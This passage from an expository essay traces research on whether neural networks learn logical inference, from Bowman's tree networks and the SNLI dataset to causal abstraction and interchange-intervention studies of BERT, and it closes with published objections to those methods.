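| Only by a negation | 7% | 0% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| One word or phrase | 24% | 28% | 72% | 64% | 72% |
| Several changes | 39% | 68% | 61% | 66% | 64% |
| Few or no content words in common | 26% | 96% | 68% | 79% | 96% |
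| All test pairs | 100% | 56.7% | 73.4% | 74.9% | 76.9% |

Bowman and colleagues took the TreeRNTN's scores on passives and negation as a sign that it had learned the relevant structures, but the scores give this only limited support. The baseline got 96% on negation, probably because a word like *no* in only one sentence of a pair is a strong clue to contradiction. The passive category probably contained only 25 pairs, since the researchers added examples until each category had at least that many. The gap between 88% and 76% would then be three pairs.

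The TreeRNTN's largest advantage over the baseline was on sentence pairs with few or no content words in common, where always answering "neutral" would have done equally well. It tied with the baseline on pairs that differ by one word or phrase, the category closest to the quantifier experiment. The SICK results showed that the tree networks could handle real sentences and imperfect parses, but not that they needed logical structure to do so. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that a system could do well on SICK without using sentence structure, though they expected more data to favour the tree networks.

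### How the project led to SNLI

In his 2023 interview with Potts, Bowman recalled that with the synthetic experiments "we weren't really convincing anyone but ourselves". SICK was too small to settle the question. In a meeting, either Potts or Manning said that Bowman could build a dataset himself if no suitable one existed. Bowman did not take the idea very seriously at first, but over the next couple of months he decided he had to do it.

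The result was the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), published in 2015. Bowman first had 10,000 to 50,000 sentence pairs in mind. After a small pilot, funding from Google allowed the team to collect about half a million, most of them in eight to ten weeks.

Online workers received a sentence describing an everyday scene and wrote three more: one that it entailed, one that it contradicted and one that it neither entailed nor contradicted. Because the technical meaning of contradiction is hard to explain, the instructions defined two sentences as contradictory if they could not plausibly both be captions of the same photo. The workers never saw any photos, because photos might have led them to rely on details that a network reading only the text would not have.

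SNLI had enough data to train neural networks, but it required less knowledge of structure than the artificial formulas did. Tran and colleagues found that a model that ignores word order could reach 77% on SNLI, while the best of three such models scored below 59% on the logic task. Bowman told Potts that so many pairs described children or dogs at a beach or park that networks could probably memorize a huge range of facts about such scenes. Bowman and Adina Williams then led the creation of MultiNLI, which draws its sentences from ten kinds of speech and writing. To his surprise, networks trained on five of these did about as well on the other five.

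### Beyond one vector per sentence

In the first SNLI experiments, neural networks roughly tied with a conventional model that used pairs of words from the two sentences as features. Better networks appeared within months, and many dropped Bowman and his advisers' design, which encoded the two sentences separately. Potts observed that models of this kind "fell away". Models that combined the sentences earlier did better, especially once they used attention to connect words across the pair. Bowman said that the team had expected people to use SNLI to test sentence vectors, but that systems for many language tasks turned out not to need a single vector for each sentence.

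Current reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering. This text serves as extra memory, so the model does not have to fit all its intermediate results into one fixed-size vector. These models can also write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

This does not guarantee success on longer problems. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) generated over 23 million statements of propositional logic with Lean proofs in *Boule or Baguette?*. They trained open language models, much weaker than the best models of 2026, to decide whether a statement was true. Some models wrote a proof first and others answered immediately. They trained all the models on statements with shorter proofs and tested them on statements with longer ones.

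Writing a proof usually helped on varied statements from across propositional logic, particularly for larger models. It hurt on a narrow set of problems that needed very long proofs, where failure to finish the proof became a serious problem. One model that wrote proofs scored 50 points lower there than its direct-answer counterpart. When Tong and colleagues checked the written steps with Lean, they found that some correct answers came with invalid proofs. Bowman's networks wrote no steps, so a similar check on their reasoning would have to examine their vectors.

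## Do correct answers show that a network has learned the logic?

A test records only a network's answers, and different procedures can give the same answers to the same questions. In *Inducing Interpretable Causal Structures in Neural Networks*, a talk at the University of Geneva, Potts (2022) illustrated this with programs that label written-out numbers as even or odd. One program correctly labels *four*, *twenty one*, *thirty two*, *thirty six* and *sixty three*. It contains a list of exactly those five numbers and answers "odd" for everything else, so it fails on *twenty two*. Another program looks up only the last word. It labels *twenty two* and *eighty nine* correctly, but its list stops at *nine*, so it labels *sixteen* as odd.

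More questions would expose either program, but a tester who cannot see the procedure does not know which questions to add. The same problem arises when we conclude that a network has learned the logic because it labels new sentence pairs correctly. Withholding whole kinds of examples from training rules out some shortcuts, and Bowman tried this in his first experiment.

### Bowman's withheld patterns

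In 2013, Bowman built about 12,000 sentence pairs and divided them into some 200 small sets. The pairs in a set all follow one reasoning pattern and have the same label. One set, for example, contains *some puppy bark* paired with *no puppy bark*, along with matching pairs for other nouns. When he trained the network on 85% of every set and tested it on the rest, it labeled every test pair correctly.

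He then chose three sets for testing and withheld increasing amounts of related data from training. At first he withheld only the test set, so the training data still included the same two quantifiers with other predicates, as in *some puppy European* and *no puppy European*. Next he withheld every set with the same pattern, and finally every example that paired the two quantifiers.

| Quantifiers in the test set | Correct label | Only the test set withheld | Same pattern withheld | Quantifier pair withheld |
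|---|---|---|---|---|
| most / no | alternation | 100% | 100% | 93.6% |
| two / all | independence | 0% | 100% | 94.7% |
| some / no | negation | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The network labeled the *some*/*no* pairs as alternation instead of negation every time in the first two settings and 84% of the time in the third. That label leaves out the fact that one of the two sentences must be true. The failure recurred with different random starting values.

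Bowman suggested that natural logic might explain the error. If training includes no examples with *some* and *no*, he wrote, the logic can derive only the weaker relation, alternation, for instance by going through *most*. But that derivation is invalid. *Some* is broader than *most*, so it does not follow that *some* excludes *no* just because *most* does. For example, *cat* excludes *dog*, but the broader term *animal* does not.

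Even a valid derivation would not explain the first setting, where the network had seen *some* and *no* correctly labeled with other predicates but still answered "alternation" every time. It may have copied the label from similar quantifiers, since *most*, *two* and *all* are related to *no* by alternation.

The *two*/*all* results are also odd, because the network got every answer wrong when Bowman held out only the test set from training, and every answer right when he removed more data. A network with a stable general meaning for each quantifier should not do worse with more evidence. Bowman took the uneven results as a sign that training could be improved. He concluded that the network had captured some of the underlying logic. The *most*/*no* results support that, but the table as a whole does not show which part of the logic the network captured.

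### What the early papers found inside the networks

The early papers contain little direct study of the networks' internal states. In their June 2014 draft, Bowman and colleagues measured the Euclidean (straight-line) distances between the vectors of logical formulas, but they left the measurements out of the later versions. Such distances can show which formulas a network represents similarly, but not whether the classifier relies on that similarity when it chooses a label.

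In 2015, Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how the networks encoded the logic. Neither logical theory nor any simple way of inspecting the learned weights gave them much insight, and they hoped further experiments would reveal some structure. Their conclusion, that the networks could learn to "faithfully reproduce logical inference behaviors", was therefore narrower than their title, *Recursive Neural Networks Can Learn Logical Semantics*.

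### Harder sentences and fair tests

Potts returned to the subject with Atticus Geiger, then a Stanford student, and others. In *Stress-Testing Neural Models of Natural Language Inference with Multiply-Quantified Sentences* (Geiger, Cases and colleagues, 2018), they generated pairs of sentences with several quantifiers, modifiers and negations, and used a theorem prover to label each pair. Most of the networks they tested lost information about which nouns, verbs and other content words a sentence contained as they built its vector.

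A failure of this kind is hard to interpret if the training data did not contain enough information to solve the task. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines when a test is fair. It describes a simple learner that is given each example's tree, with the correct value at every node. The learner memorizes what each function in the tree returns for each input. A training set is fair if this learner can solve the whole task from it.

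Their small example uses *if ... then*, *not*, and the values true and false. The training set has four sentences:

- *If true, then false*
- *If true, then not false*
- *If false, then not true*
- *If false, then true*

The training examples apply *not* to both truth values and *if ... then* to all four combinations of values. A learner that works out the value of each part can therefore evaluate *if true, then not true*, which it has never seen. *Not true* is false, so the whole sentence has the same value as *if true, then false*, which is false.

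By this standard, Geiger and colleagues judged Bowman's tests unfair when he withheld a whole pattern or quantifier pair. They also judged Veldhoen and Zuidema's test on de Morgan's laws unfair. Their criticism does not apply to the setting where Bowman withheld only the test set, and the network also failed on *some* and *no* in that setting.

A network may still do well on a test that this definition counts as unfair. Bowman's network scored above 93% on *most*/*no* and *two*/*all* in such settings. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) disputes using the definition to dismiss difficult tests, and notes confusion over whether it states a necessary condition or only a sufficient one.

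For their own test, Geiger and colleagues used sentences such as *every baker eats no bread*, which contradicts *no angry baker eats no bread*. To keep the test fair, they supplied the correct relation between matching phrases during training, and they made the training set as small as fairness allowed. A plain TreeRNN scored 53.7% and an LSTM 52.5%. A tree network that merged the two sentences phrase by phrase scored 80.2%, or 90.3% with a tensor.

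Geiger and colleagues blamed the failures on Bowman's design, which represents each sentence as a single vector. Poor training may also have held back the TreeRNN, which scored 67% on its training data. The LSTM scored 98% on its training data, so its problem was generalizing to new examples.

The same design means that the 2015 networks did not follow the steps of natural logic. Natural logic starts from the relations between matching words, such as *reptiles* and *turtles*, but a network that encodes *all reptiles walk* separately from the other sentence cannot store that relation as it does so. The networks might still have used another valid procedure, such as representing when each sentence is true and then comparing the results.

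### Changing a network's internal state

In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) looked for a specific procedure inside a network. They studied BERT, a transformer that Google had trained on large amounts of text, and built 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ by one word. In 1,202 of these pairs, the word comes after *not*, which reverses the entailment.

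After training on SNLI, BERT scored 94.4% on the pairs without *not* and 2.2% on those with it. It was apparently ignoring the negation. Only 38 SNLI examples have negation in both sentences, so training on it did little to correct this. After further training on negated pairs, BERT scored 90.0% on negated pairs that involved different words. Geiger and colleagues considered this weak evidence that it had learned a general rule, because success on such a test does not guarantee any particular internal structure.

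The procedure they had in mind first finds the relation between the two words that differ, then reverses it if the sentences contain *not*. Thomas Icard, a Stanford philosopher and logician, had pointed out in 2017 that a procedure like this can be treated as a causal model. Such a model predicts what the answer would be if the stored word relation were different.

An interchange intervention tests such a prediction by replacing part of the network's internal state with its state on another input. Consider *they didn't move* and *they didn't swim*, where the first sentence entails the second:

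1. In the proposed procedure, the word relation is *move* ⊐ *swim*, because everything that swims moves. The *not* reverses this to ⊏, so the answer is entailment.
2. The researchers run the network on *they swam* and *they moved*. They save the vector from the place where they think the network stores the word relation, which is now *swim* ⊏ *move*.
3. They run the original pair again, but insert the saved vector at that place and let the network finish.
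4. If they are right, the rest of the network now reverses ⊏ instead of ⊐, and the answer changes to reverse entailment. (The 2020 data have only two labels, so this counts as "neutral".)

The hypothesis also predicts that inserting a vector from another pair with the relation ⊐ should not change the answer. This matters because almost any damage to a network can change its answers, whereas the hypothesis predicts which replacements will do so and what the new answer will be.

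Geiger and colleagues ran about seven million of these interventions at the most promising of 36 places in BERT. They found four groups of examples, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 members, in which every replacement had the predicted effect. Random effects would almost never produce a group of even 20. The largest group is under 4% of the data, though the search was not exhaustive and could have missed larger ones. This is good evidence that BERT used the procedure on some inputs, but it leaves most of BERT's correct answers unexplained.

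An older method, probing, trains a small classifier to read information from a network's vectors. Probes found the word relation in almost every location tested in BERT, but a network can contain information that it never uses. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a simple network that adds three numbers. One of its internal values is the sum of the first two numbers, and a probe can read that sum perfectly. But the network multiplies this value by zero, so changing it has no effect on the answer.

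### The 2021 test of natural logic

The 2021 paper turned interchange interventions into a general method called causal abstraction analysis. Researchers state a simple causal model, match its variables to parts of the network, and check whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part. If it always does, the model is a causal abstraction of the network.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to the hardest version of their 2019 task. BERT, which had no built-in alignment between the sentences, scored 88.5%, while a simpler baseline, an LSTM that reads in both directions, scored 46.3%. Without its earlier training on text, BERT scored about 49%.

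The causal model was the tree of natural logic, which computes the relation between each pair of matching phrases on the way to a final answer. Geiger and colleagues tested one relation at a time, trying dozens of places in the network for each. They used 1,000 examples that the network had labeled correctly, which gave a million ordered pairs for interventions. For each relation, they looked for the largest group of examples in which every replacement, in either direction, gave the answer natural logic predicted. At least one replacement in the group had to change the answer.

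| Relation tested | Largest group, BERT | Largest group, LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Object noun phrases (*odd idea*, *idea*) | 38.3% | 0.7% |
| Negation | 21.4% | 0.7% |
| Verb phrases | 11.4% | 0.4% |
| Subject noun phrases | 6.7% | 1.0% |

The contrast with the LSTM is strong evidence that BERT's success was related to this structure. Interventions also showed that the relation between the object noun phrases affected the answer in only a few places, although probes could decode it nearly everywhere.

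The 38.3% should be read with care because a group needs only one replacement that was supposed to change something, and may include many that were not. Geiger and colleagues also tried alternative models that added or removed words from the object noun phrases. All did worse, but some only slightly. Adding the subject noun of the first sentence, which natural logic would treat separately, gave 37.2%. Because the team tested each relation on its own, the results do not establish that BERT carried out the whole tree of steps on any one example.

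### Did the early work anticipate causal abstraction?

Geiger and colleagues kept several elements of the early papers, including MacCartney and Manning's seven relations and the use of data generated from a formal grammar. Trees were also central to both projects, but Bowman and his advisers built the tree into the network, while Geiger and colleagues used a tree as a hypothesis about a network that had no tree built in.

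Icard's work also links these papers. Bowman suggested in 2013 that a formal study of natural logic, following Icard, could clarify what to expect from a learned model. The 2019 definition of fairness does something similar for training sets. Icard later supplied the idea of treating procedures as causal models and co-authored the 2021 paper.

In the early experiments, Bowman and colleagues varied the training data and the inputs, and measured the outputs and some distances between vectors. They did not replace an internal state to test a prediction about its role. Causal abstraction uses such replacements to distinguish information the network merely stores from information it uses.

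The published record supports a connection between the projects, but it doesn't show that one was designed as the start of the other. The 2019 paper cites the 2015 experiments together with Veldhoen and Zuidema's argument that the networks had not found a general solution. The 2020 and 2021 papers cite formal work on causality as the source of their causal method. In his 2022 talk, Potts motivated the method by the limits of behavioral tests and probes. His example of a network from the 2010s was the 2013 sentiment model he had built with Socher and others. Given the shared people and ideas, it is reasonable to infer that the experiments with Bowman led him toward causal abstraction.

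Potts (2023) was more explicit about what the method has achieved. In the seminar summary *Causal abstraction for faithful, human-interpretable model explanations*, he wrote that the best language models often develop "interpretable, quasi-symbolic solutions" to hard tasks. He added that researchers were still far from understanding the models well enough to guarantee even limited kinds of safety.

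### Objections to the method

Networks often spread a piece of information across many numbers in a vector, mixed with other information. Later versions of causal abstraction therefore learn an alignment map, a function that rearranges the vector so that each variable has its own part. Researchers then replace only one variable's part and convert the vector back to its original form.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, this map can match any network to any algorithm if there is no limit on the map's complexity. They demonstrated the problem on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The task was to complete sentences like *When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to ...* with the right name. With a flexible enough map, the interventions gave the predicted answer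 100% of the time. In effect, the map had learned the algorithm the researchers were looking for in the network.

The proof does not directly undermine the 2020 and 2021 results, because those experiments replaced whole vectors and learned no map. Later work mostly uses linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues agree that these avoid the problem. But they see no principled reason to assume that networks store everything linearly, and they cite evidence that some do not, including a 2024 paper that Potts co-wrote. They also found that the map could be simpler in models that had trained for longer. The complexity of the map may therefore be informative, even though a perfect score alone is not.

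Another concern is that interventions can put a network into states that never occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) gave a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, which Potts co-wrote. Suppose all of a network's natural states for some class lie within a circle of radius 1, with the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found such shifts with three common intervention methods.

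A shift is harmless for many purposes if it does not affect later layers. It can mislead if it activates a pathway that the network does not normally use and that happens to give the predicted answer. The experiment would then appear to confirm that the network follows a procedure it does not ordinarily use. Replacing a whole vector, as in 2021, avoids part of this problem because the network produced that vector on a real input, but the vector may still form an unnatural combination with the surrounding states.

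As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the altered states closer to natural ones. In a language model with seven billion weights, the penalty reduced the shifts without making the interventions less accurate. They presented the method as a first step and noted that a shift alone does not make an earlier result wrong.
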